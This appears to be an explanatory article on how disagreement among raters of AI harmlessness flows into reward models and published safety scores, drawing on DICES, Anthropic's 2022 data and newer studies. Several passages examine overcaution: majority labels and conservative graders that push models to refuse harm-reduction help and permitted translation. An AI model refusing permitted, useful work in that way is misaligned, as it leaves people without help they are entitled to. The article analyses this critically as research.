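# How annotator disagreement in harmlessness labels propagates into reward models and safety metrics

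## How does a rater's judgment of harm become a reward and a safety score?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn to predict text and later learn how to behave. Raters, who may be people or AI models, judge which answers are harmful, and each judgment is called a harmlessness label. Developers use these labels in the later training and in the safety tests they publish with each release, which count how often the finished model gives harmful answers. Raters often disagree, so both the training and the test results depend on how developers handle conflicting labels.

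In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man tells a chatbot that he will inject heroin tonight whatever anyone says, and asks how to make it less dangerous. Answer A advises him to use sterile equipment, have someone with him, and keep an overdose-reversal drug within reach, and it includes some detail of technique. Answer B declines and gives a helpline number. Five raters read both answers.

All five raters call B safe. Three call A unsafe because it describes technique in detail. The fourth calls A safe but thinks B carries less risk. The fifth also calls A safe but thinks B is more harmful, because it gives nothing useful to a man who is going to inject anyway.

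### Two kinds of label

The panel has now produced two kinds of harmlessness label. In the safe/unsafe labels on a single answer, the panel splits 3–2 for calling A unsafe. In the preference pair (two answers to one prompt), raters choose B over A as less harmful by 4–1. The counts differ because the fourth rater labeled A safe but still chose B as less harmful. A preference choice ranks two answers without establishing whether either is safe, so the preferred answer could be the less harmful of two bomb recipes. A safe/unsafe label does classify each answer against a threshold, but it doesn't rank answers that receive the same label.

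Some datasets contain both safety labels and comparisons between answers. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has safe/unsafe labels on 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, which a team of 28 people assigned jointly with AI. It also has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate judgments of which answer is more helpful and which is safer.

Raters may disagree because of error, unclear rules or different values, and the label does not record which. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. Which answer a rater prefers depends on how that rater ranks three reasonable principles, namely accuracy, referral to experts and sparing the user anxiety, but the dataset records only the preferred answer.

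Next, developers usually reduce the several ratings to one reference label per item, most often by majority vote. For the heroin question, the reference labels are "A is unsafe" and "B is less harmful". A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that reward models currently learn to predict the majority label, and that developers filter out or downweight the items with the most disagreement. The majority label also depends on who is on the panel. In the heroin case, replacing one rater could flip it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

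### From labels to a reward

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. To learn that number from choices, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. A reward learned from choices alone therefore has no natural zero and no fixed point where "unsafe" begins.

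Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable. For a pair with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

averaged over all pairs. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), which means that training pushes hard while the model ranks the pair wrongly and ever more gently as the gap widens.

If the dataset holds only the majority label, "B is less harmful", the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the gap becomes. If it holds all five choices, the loss is −4 log σ(gap) − log σ(−gap), which is lowest where σ(gap) = 4/5, at a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. In practice, gaps stay finite because a reward model fits many pairs at once and training ends, but the majority label still pushes the model toward more certainty than the panel's four-to-one vote supports.

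Ji and colleagues train a separate cost model for harm and use their safe/unsafe labels to set the missing zero point. They add terms to the comparison loss that push an answer's cost above zero if it is labeled unsafe and below zero if it is labeled safe.

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.5 and a gap of 1.39, which corresponds to four out of five raters preferring the refusal, that factor is 16. A model that used to give the two answers equally often, and no others, would now refuse 94% of the time.

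Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a reward model. It expresses an answer's reward as β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the language model and its probability under the reference model, plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the developer can train the language model directly on preference pairs, using the same labels, including their mistakes.

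### From labels to an unsafe rate

The second path leads to a published safety score. A developer runs the model on a fixed set of test prompts and reports either the unsafe rate, which is the share of answers counted as harmful, or its complement. People cannot read every answer from every version of a model, so developers use software to classify the answers. Developers train a safety classifier on safe/unsafe labels. A judge model, a language model instructed to grade answers, can work without such training, but developers still need human labels to check it.

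The two paths can start from a single dataset. Ji and colleagues train a safety classifier on their labels and report 93% accuracy. They also train a cost model on the same dataset, use it to make language models safer, and propose it as a tool for evaluating other models. As a check, they asked people to grade answers for safety, and the cost model's zero point matched the graders' line between safe and unsafe. This is good evidence that the cost model reproduces its raters' standard, but it doesn't show whether that standard is right.

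The difference matters because the same kind of label is used for both training and evaluation. Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 20 are plainly harmful and 40 resemble answer A. The reference labels count all 60 as unsafe. A classifier trained on such labels flags all 60, so its measured accuracy is perfect and the unsafe rate is 6%. By the standard of the fourth and fifth raters, the rate should be 2%. If the developer then trains the model on the same labels and the next version refuses in those 40 cases, the unsafe rate drops to 2% and the classifier's measured accuracy is still perfect. By the two raters' standard, however, the model still gives all 20 harmful answers and has lost 40 useful ones. Independent errors in the training and test labels would at least show up as disagreement between the classifier and the reference labels. Developers can't detect an error common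 to both from the score, so they need labels from another source.

Answers much like A do affect published figures. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful single-message requests, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap comes from questions about illegal substances. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it made its grading "deliberately conservative" to see more kinds of failure, and many of the flagged answers actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule for such answers would probably close much of the gap. With the standing instructions that the claude.ai website adds, Fable 5.1 scores 99.53% and Opus 5 scores 98.54%, which reverses their order.

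Graders can also be stricter than the rules they apply. OpenAI traced one poor score for its model GPT-5.5 to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translation.

### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting a reference label, it helps to know how well the raters agreed. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, is a poor guide when harm is rare, because two people who called everything safe without reading it would agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

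κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same proportion of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were pooled and shuffled. Alpha can be computed for any number of raters, with missing ratings and on graded scales. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

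Two raters label 1,000 answers in each of two invented test sets:

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 940 | 475 |
| Both say unsafe | 10 | 475 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 25 | 25 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 25 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance agreement | 0.932 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Alpha | 0.26 | 0.90 |

In the rare-harm set, each rater calls 3.5% of answers unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.035² + 0.965², or about 0.932, and raw agreement can't be much higher than chance. The low kappa still reflects real disagreement about which answers are unsafe. Of the 60 answers that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only 10, compared with 475 out of 525 in the other set. An unsafe rate depends on the flagged answers, and 95% raw agreement hides how unreliable those flags are.

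Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Close to half of the answers in the dataset from Ji and colleagues are unsafe. The same raters, judging the same way, would probably get a lower kappa on everyday chatbot traffic, where harm is much rarer.

### AI raters and written policies

By 2025 the laboratories had handed much of this labelling to AI raters that follow written policies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5. One score, s, between 0 and 1, measures how far an answer complies with the company's content policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. The reward is their product, h × s. Suppose answer A has h = 0.9, and B, which at least points to a helpline, has h = 0.5 and s = 1. Then A gets a higher reward than B whenever its safety score exceeds about 0.56. If two defensible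 readings of the policy put A's safety score on opposite sides of that threshold, they would train opposite behaviour, even though no panel votes on the heroin question any more.

Yuan and colleagues also used a reasoning model to measure safety. It graded answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic against the policy for each category. As a check, three to five people reviewed each of 2,000 comparisons on illicit behaviour and rated each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), with 2 and above counted as safe. They rated 90% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version safe, against 85% for the older model o3, which matched the direction of the automatic result. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, which makes the check more independent. Their ratings support the ranking of the two models, but they cannot show whether the automatic grader labels any particular answer correctly,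 since a reviewer who disagrees with it may be applying a different standard.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI still measures safety against its own policies. The main safety figure is the share of responses and actions that those policies do not disallow. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies and graders change.

Training still uses human labels. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models, describes a reward that combines a model trained on human preference data with a "Critic", a model prompted to grade answers by fixed rubrics. The safety reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) learns from preference pairs that expert human raters labelled. At Anthropic, Claude uses the company's constitution, a long statement of the values Claude should hold, to produce training data that includes rankings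 of possible answers. Yet the Anthropic card of September 2026 lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks of paid crowd workers, and the company's policy experts read test transcripts by hand. On this evidence, AI raters do much of the routine labelling, while people write the policies, supply some of the preference data and check samples.

AI raters are appealing because they can label consistently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes definitions of each harm category detailed enough that different models and raters reach the same label. The resulting "golden labels" are used both to train classifiers and to evaluate detectors. This consistency would raise kappa, perhaps close to 1. But if the definition of drug-related harm is too broad, every rater that follows it will flag answer A. A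 classifier trained on their labels will flag it too, and a test based on the same labels will count that as correct.

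## How often do raters disagree about harm?

In datasets that have measured agreement, two people independently judging whether an AI answer is harmful give the same verdict roughly 55% to 75% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. After correcting for chance, most agreement scores fall between about 0.2 and 0.5. The few higher scores come from datasets that used screened raters or asked a different question.

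### DICES: 104 people, the same 350 conversations

The most detailed measurement comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which large groups of people rated 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. The people chatting had instructions to provoke an unsafe answer, and each conversation had at most five turns. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply, with the earlier turns as context.

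The collection has two parts. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged a portion of 990 conversations, so 60 to 70 raters judged each conversation, on 24 criteria. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations on 16 criteria. Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item. The collection has about 2.5 million ratings if every answer to every question counts separately, or about 115,000 if one person judging one conversation counts as one rating.

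Having every rater label every conversation is expensive, but it makes strict raters easier to identify. When raters see different conversations, someone who often answers "unsafe" may be strict or may have been given worse conversations. In DICES-350 all raters saw the same conversations, so only the first explanation is possible. The team also removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The figures below come from the remaining 104 raters and their 36,400 judgments, so they exclude the most obvious carelessness.

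The 16 questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy on polarizing topics and endorsements. Raters answer "yes" (unsafe), "no" or "unsure". A rater's overall label is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise. Under this rule, just over 60% of judgments were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The rule is sensitive to mistakes. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of questions at random would label 28% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98^16).

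*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports a Krippendorff's alpha for these overall labels of 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women and 0.175 between men and women. Every pair of raters falls into one of these three groups, so alpha for the whole pool must be about 0.17. With this mix of labels, two raters would agree on about 48% of conversations by chance. An alpha of 0.17 means that they actually agreed on about 57%.

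Agreement looks much higher by another measure. On average, about 70% of the raters in a group chose that group's most common label. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may be lower because it overcorrects for the excess of safe labels, or because large pools contain more pairs who can differ. The second explanation seems doubtful, because alpha averages over pairs, and extra pairs don't by themselves lower an average. The two numbers are compatible either way, since a group can have a clear majority even when agreement between individuals is weak. If 70% of people choose one label and 30% another, two people picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

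### Do demographic groups explain the disagreement?

GRASP measures whether raters in a group agree with one another more than with other raters. It divides alpha within the group by the equivalent score between the group and all other raters. A ratio of 1 means group membership makes no difference to agreement. To test a result, the method shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters many times and checks how often a random group looks as distinctive as the real one.

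Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect in DICES-350. Among racial and ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a ratio of within-group to cross-group agreement significantly different from 1, at 1.14. Combining race and gender gave larger differences. White men had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with others, a ratio of 1.26, and they preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women had the lowest ratio, 0.54. They agreed less with one another (0.073) than with the rest of the pool (0.134), so they did not share a view of safety in these data.

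These results rest on few people, including nine White men and nine Asian women, and only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction for multiple tests. More importantly, even the most cohesive group, Latine women, had an alpha of just 0.238, so most of the disagreement is between people who share a race and gender. A balanced panel makes it less likely that one group's standard becomes the reference label, but its members will still disagree.

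Which groups matter also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to D3, a set of 4,554 social media comments that about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Alpha was even lower, about 0.11 among men and among women, and this time age and region did matter.

The largest disagreement in DICES-350 is between the crowd and the experts. The experts were in-house trust and safety specialists who write rater guidelines and oversee evaluations. One specialist labeled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse. Switching from the crowd's reference labels to the experts' would therefore raise the share of unsafe conversations by about 26 percentage points,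 with no change in the chatbot. The crowd was more lenient even though a single "yes" out of 16 was enough to make a rater's label "unsafe".

### The datasets that trained earlier models

The public datasets that researchers used to train reward models report less about rater agreement than DICES, which, unlike them, was built to study disagreement. These datasets are now mostly of historical interest because their answers come from much weaker models, but they shaped the methods that later sections examine.

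The best-known data comes from Anthropic in 2022. For the harmlessness part, crowd workers tried to draw harmful answers out of a model and picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn, using their own idea of harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.26.

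The 63% agreement figure comes from 320 comparisons that mix helpfulness with harmlessness, and if Anthropic drew them at random, only about 100 would concern harm. Anthropic also kept a comparison only if the original worker expressed more than the weakest available preference, and agreement on the discarded near-ties would presumably have been lower. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports higher agreement, 72.6% among the raters who produced its training data and 77.3% in a separate group. The first group had passed a screening test, and both groups judged the general quality of answers, of which harm was only one part.

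Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the harmlessness data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read about 4,200 answers that workers had preferred as less harmful and sorted them into three categories. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model said nothing useful, and 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. The prompts also varied widely, from violent crime to a question about what to write in alphabet soup.

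To check their own consistency, the auditors labeled 400 answers a second time and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. This measures agreement on the three audit categories, so it doesn't directly measure how often the original workers would have agreed. One disputed answer expressed a preference for the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational. One auditor called that answer harmful and another called it acceptable.

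The category totals barely changed between the two rounds, which Chehbouni and colleagues find reassuring. In one round, 184 answers were labeled unhelpful and 162 harmful; in the other, 183 and 170. With these proportions, a kappa of 0.50 implies that about 120 of the 400 answers (30%) got different labels in the two rounds, so the changes mostly canceled out. Stable totals may be good enough for a published percentage, but a reward model learns from individual answers, so the 120 changed labels matter more for training.

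BeaverTails, from 2023, gave raters more structure. They checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In a sibling project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to combine both into one overall preference. Splitting the question helps, presumably because raters no longer have to weigh helpfulness against risk, but they still disagreed on safety about a third of the time.

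Ji and colleagues credit the joint labeling by people and AI in PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset related to BeaverTails, with "significantly enhancing consistency", but they give no figure for the gain in the body of their paper. They also mention that raters varied in how they assigned the 19 harm categories, some of which overlap heavily, such as economic crime and white-collar crime. Consistency under joint labeling is hard to interpret because agreement scores assume independent judgments, and raters who see the same AI suggestion before deciding may agree because of it.

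### Newer measurements

More recent figures come from smaller and more specialized sets. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, studied harm to people with disabilities, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to see whether an egg is done. They wrote 175 prompts and collected 525 answers from three models. The raters, who included the paper's authors, had both lived experience of disability and professional expertise.

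All four raters scored every prompt for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.632. Two raters then labeled each answer harmful or safe. Agreement on these labels (kappa) averaged only 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, apparently depending on which two raters were paired. By subject, agreement was highest on prompts about physical harm and stereotyping. It was close to chance on prompts about pity (0.09), where raters had to decide whether a sympathetic answer was patronizing.

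The pairs disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers, or 27.2%. A fifth rater then labeled 57 of these harmful and 86 safe. The unsafe rate was 17.5% among the answers the pairs agreed on and 23.6% across all answers, using the fifth rater's labels for the disputed ones. Counting every disputed answer as safe would have given 12.8%, and counting every one as harmful would have given 40%. Including the disputed answers changed the unsafe rate but not the order of the three models.

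*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher agreement. Raters read the written reasoning that models produce before answering and gave each sentence one of 16 labels for its role, such as overriding a refusal, breaking a harmful task into steps or noting a risk. Two groups of four raters labeled 359 and 332 sentences. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected agreement score for more than two raters, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Both scores measure agreement before the raters met to resolve their differences.

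Low agreement among crowd workers also appears in recent work. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 answers on how well an assistant supports its user's agency, with about five ratings per answer. Alpha between one rater and the average of the others was 0.320, even though the study included attention checks. Rating support for agency is similar to judging harm, though not the same.

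### Why these scores don't form a ranking

| Source | What raters judged | Items | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Which of two answers is more helpful, or more harmful | 320 | One worker, checked by researchers | 63% raw |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Preferred answer: acceptable, unhelpful or harmful | 400 | 2 | κ = 0.50 |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, on DICES-350 | Chatbot reply: safe, unsafe or unsure | 350 | 104 | α ≈ 0.17 |
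| Kim and colleagues, prompts | Harmfulness from 1 to 5 | 175 | 4 | α = 0.632 |
| Kim and colleagues, answers | Harmful or safe | 525 | 2 | Mean κ = 0.31 |
| Kakkar and colleagues | Role of a sentence, 16 options | 359 and 332 | 4 | Fleiss' κ = 0.74 and 0.80 |

Corrected agreement scores depend on how common the "harmful" label is as well as on how often raters agree, so the table does not show that the HarmThoughts raters were four times as reliable as the DICES raters. Pairs of DisaBench raters agreed on 73% of answers, almost exactly the rate among OpenAI's training raters in 2022. For a choice between two answers, where chance agreement is 50%, a rate of 73% gives a corrected score of about 0.45. In DisaBench, only about a quarter of the individual labels were "harmful", which raised chance agreement to about 61% and lowered the corrected score to 0.31.

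The choice of items affects agreement at least as much. DICES-350 consists of deliberately provocative conversations, sampled evenly from those already labeled safe and unsafe, and the experts rated most of them as debatable or worse. The same 104 people would show excellent agreement on a set made up of recipes and bomb-making instructions. In DisaBench, the same small team agreed well on physical harm but hardly at all on pity.

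Training and screening raters can also raise agreement scores. Kakkar and colleagues tested 12 candidates on the label pairs that are easiest to confuse and kept the eight who scored above 60%. The resulting kappa shows that selected people can apply a detailed scheme consistently, but not that people agree about what is harmful, because the raters were identifying what a sentence does in reasoning that another dataset had already classed as harmful or partly harmful. Aroyo and colleagues instead recruited for variety. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement, as the DisaBench answers show.

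Finally, the task changes with the rating scale and with whether raters judge prompts or answers. On a graded scale, alpha usually treats a 4 against a 5 as a small disagreement, but with a harmful/safe label, any difference across the threshold counts as a complete one. The four DisaBench raters had median scores ranging from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Raters like these can agree on which prompts are worse and still disagree on which are harmful. Prompts may also be easier to judge than answers. A request for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote is plainly hostile, while the reply may mix compliance with objections. The DisaBench results don't show how much of the drop from 0.632 to 0.31 is due to what was rated, because the scale and the number of raters changed at the same time.

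### What one label per item leaves out

In Anthropic's data, the person who held the conversation also chose between the responses, so each comparison has only one label. We therefore can't tell from the data how many other people would have chosen differently. Finding out requires hiring new raters to judge the same items, as the auditors did, and the result depends partly on who those raters are.

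A single label cannot show disagreement, and even three labels can miss it. If 60% of potential raters would call a conversation unsafe and 40% would call it safe, three raters will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). In about a quarter of those cases, they will agree on "safe", the minority view. A dataset with three labels per item therefore contains some contested items that are indistinguishable from those on which nearly everyone agrees.

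Information about raters' doubt is also lost. The DICES raters could answer "unsure", and did so for 6% of their overall labels. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly each worker preferred an answer, but the project dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A reward model trained on this data gets the same training signal from a worker who found one answer slightly worse as from one who found it appalling.

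## Do raters disagree through error, unclear rules or different values?

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why raters disagree. Raters make errors when they misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. Rules are unclear when a policy's wording allows more than one reading. Raters with different values may disagree about what is harmful even when they understand the task and the policy in the same way.

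Suppose a user asks a chatbot for insults about immigrants and the chatbot declines. A rater who should judge only the reply makes an error if they label it unsafe because the user's message was hateful. Raters can also disagree because a rule is unclear. If a policy bans "offensive language" and a history answer quotes a slur from an old poster, one rater might apply the ban to every slur and another only to slurs used as insults. Both have followed the rule, which doesn't cover quotation. In the heroin question from the start, raters can disagree because their values differ. They can agree on what answer A contains and what the man will probably do with it, and still disagree about whether a chatbot should describe injection technique to him.

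A majority vote treats errors, unclear rules and different values the same way, but they need different responses. Errors call for better training, clearer task instructions and quality control, and an unclear rule needs rewriting. Neither remedy helps when raters hold different values, as in the heroin question. Someone then has to decide whose standard counts, or whether to keep more than one.

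Majority voting corrects rater errors much better than it resolves differences in values. If five raters share a standard and each errs independently on 20% of items, their majority is wrong on about 6%, and a larger panel brings that close to zero. If instead raters never err, but 60% hold one standard and 40% another, a panel of five will side with the minority on 32% of the items where the standards conflict. A larger panel makes the 60% verdict nearly certain, but two people in five still reject it, and the vote count is no reason to call them mistaken. A single 3–2 split could result from either error or different values.

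### Where the borders blur

Clarifying a rule often means making a choice about values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes it more precise has to favor someone's idea of equality. To permit quoting the slur on the poster, the policy's author must likewise decide that teaching history outweighs the distress some readers will feel. Raters who seemed to interpret the rule differently may actually disagree about that decision.

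Raters' comments show how hard it can be to tell whether a single label reflects error, unclear rules or different values. In *Just a Strange Pic*, by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 637 people judged whether AI-generated images were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and how harmful they were. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images. The raters left 5,372 comments, many of which mentioned problems outside those categories, such as distorted faces or an image that didn't match its prompt. One rater found an image scary because most people would take the red paint in it for blood.

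A rater who flagged the paint could have made an error, since the image shows no violence. The rater could also have given a fair reading of a rule that doesn't cover images that only look violent, or could believe that frightening people is itself a harm. The label is the same in each case. We can't tell from the comments how common such reasoning is, because raters commented on only 16.8% of the images they judged and a third of the raters never commented.

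Wang and colleagues also asked raters how harmful they found each image and, separately, how harmful they thought other people would find it. Raters consistently gave higher scores on the second question. If a form asks only "Is this harmful?", each rater has to choose which of the two questions to answer, and some of the resulting disagreement will look like a difference in values when it is caused by the ambiguous wording.

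### Inferring a rater's rules from the labels

Developers could ask raters to explain every label, but that is expensive, and people often give reasons that did not drive their decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model, which is a small statistical model of one rater. They build it in three steps:

1. GPT-4o goes through the answers in BeaverTails and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group the rest under summary terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.

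2. An embedding model turns every text and every concept into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings have similar numbers. The concepts closest to a text count as present in it, about ten per text on average. Each text is now a row of 483 ones and zeros.

3. For each rater, the researchers fit a simple model that predicts "unsafe" from that row. One version is a set of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions drugs and gives instructions, or if it mentions ammunition". The other is a regression.

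The regression has the form

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃), with every w ≥ 0

where each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, σ is the logistic function, and w is the weight this rater appears to give the concept. As no weight can be negative, a text counts as safe until enough concepts push it over the threshold. Oesterling and colleagues chose this because people can list what makes a text unsafe much more easily than everything that makes one safe.

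The choice makes cases like answer A harder to model. A rater may think that advice about an overdose-reversal drug makes injection instructions less harmful, but no concept in the model can lower the predicted harm. The researchers would have to add a separate concept for instructions that lack such advice.

Since every rater's model uses the same concepts, the researchers can compare raters directly. As a check, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, then fitted a model to each set of labels. The concepts unique to the first model were about drugs, and those unique to the second were about weapons. They also edited texts to remove the concepts behind an "unsafe" prediction, and in most cases the AI rater's new label matched the model's. Some edits were poor, such as when the editing model just added a note that the text was fictional.

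On BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, the regression matched 73% to 82% of the ordinary labels from five AI raters, depending on the rater, and 90% of the dataset's own human labels. The rules did about as well, at 71% to 83% and 91%. On WildGuardMix, a second safety dataset, both versions scored between 74% and 80%. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80% on AI raters, but the regression exceeds that for only three of the five on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix. The rules also miss many unsafe labels, catching 78% of those from GPT-4o-mini but only 47% of those from the small model Qwen3-4B.

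The regression gets 18% to 27% of an AI rater's labels wrong, and any two of the five AI raters disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails items, even when both came from the same developer. A modest difference between two fitted models may therefore come from poor fit and not from the raters. The drugs-and-weapons check doesn't rule this out, because a blanket exemption for a whole category is far easier to detect than an ordinary difference in judgment.

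Oesterling and colleagues suggest that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabeled the data. This is a guess based on disagreement among five AI raters, and it assumes that people disagree at least as much. The raters are small or dated models, and the dataset comes without detailed guidelines, so the conflict rate is weak evidence about current models that grade against a long written policy.

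### What the method found in human ratings

The researchers then studied DICES-350, in which every rater judged the same 350 conversations. They wrote a new list of concepts for it, including what each side does, such as "the model changes the subject". They fitted rules to each rater's labels and to the expert labels, and looked for rules that a rater followed and the experts didn't.

Some raters labeled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues class this as an error, since the task was to judge the reply. Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject without objecting to what the user had said, and others flagged replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute both patterns to unclear rules, because the instructions didn't specify whether deflecting or asking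 a question was good enough.

The researchers sort disagreements by interpreting examples. A rater who flags a friendly reply to a racist user may have judged the wrong part of the conversation, or may believe that friendliness toward racism is harmful. The fitted rule could look the same in either case. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

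The paper describes ratings from all 123 people, which would include the 19 whom the DICES team removed for poor work, so errors may be more common than in the cleaned data. The search also looked for rules that made a rater stricter than the experts, but when the crowd's majority disagreed with the experts, it was usually more lenient. All three patterns therefore concern the smaller share of those disagreements.

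The method also revealed differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters called this unsafe, but most older raters did not. Such examples help find gaps in a policy, but they are weak evidence of generational differences because some contrasts will appear by chance across several groups and hundreds of conversations. Oesterling and colleagues don't compare their groups with randomly formed ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues made that comparison on the cleaned data and found that age alone had no significant effect on agreement.

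### Going against agreed principles

Buyl and colleagues focus on the rules, comparing raters to judges, who must apply broad principles to particular cases. They call raters' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion". Raters need it when principles conflict or don't settle the matter. When all the relevant principles favor the same answer, choosing the other one looks more like a mistake.

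To measure this, they took 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up rules for a chatbot with public input. These 21 were the project's seed statements, which its organizers supplied as examples before the public voted and added its own. For every preference pair, GPT-4o judged each principle separately and recorded which answer followed it better, or neither. A pair then falls into one of three groups:

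- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

Principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs from HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) and PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues then measured the share of consensus pairs in which the rater had chosen the answer that the principles opposed, which they call "arbitrariness".

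| Who chose | HH-RLHF (harmlessness part) | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, main preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, helpfulness only | – | 20.0% |
| People, safety only | – | 14.0% |
| Two reward models trained on the data | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

"Arbitrariness" is a strong word for these figures. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic's workers were told to use their own idea of harm, so they broke no rule by choosing differently. A pair also counts as consensus when only one principle, such as "be obedient", favors an answer and the other 20 favor neither. Raters who were asked only which answer was more helpful had good reason to ignore principles about safety.

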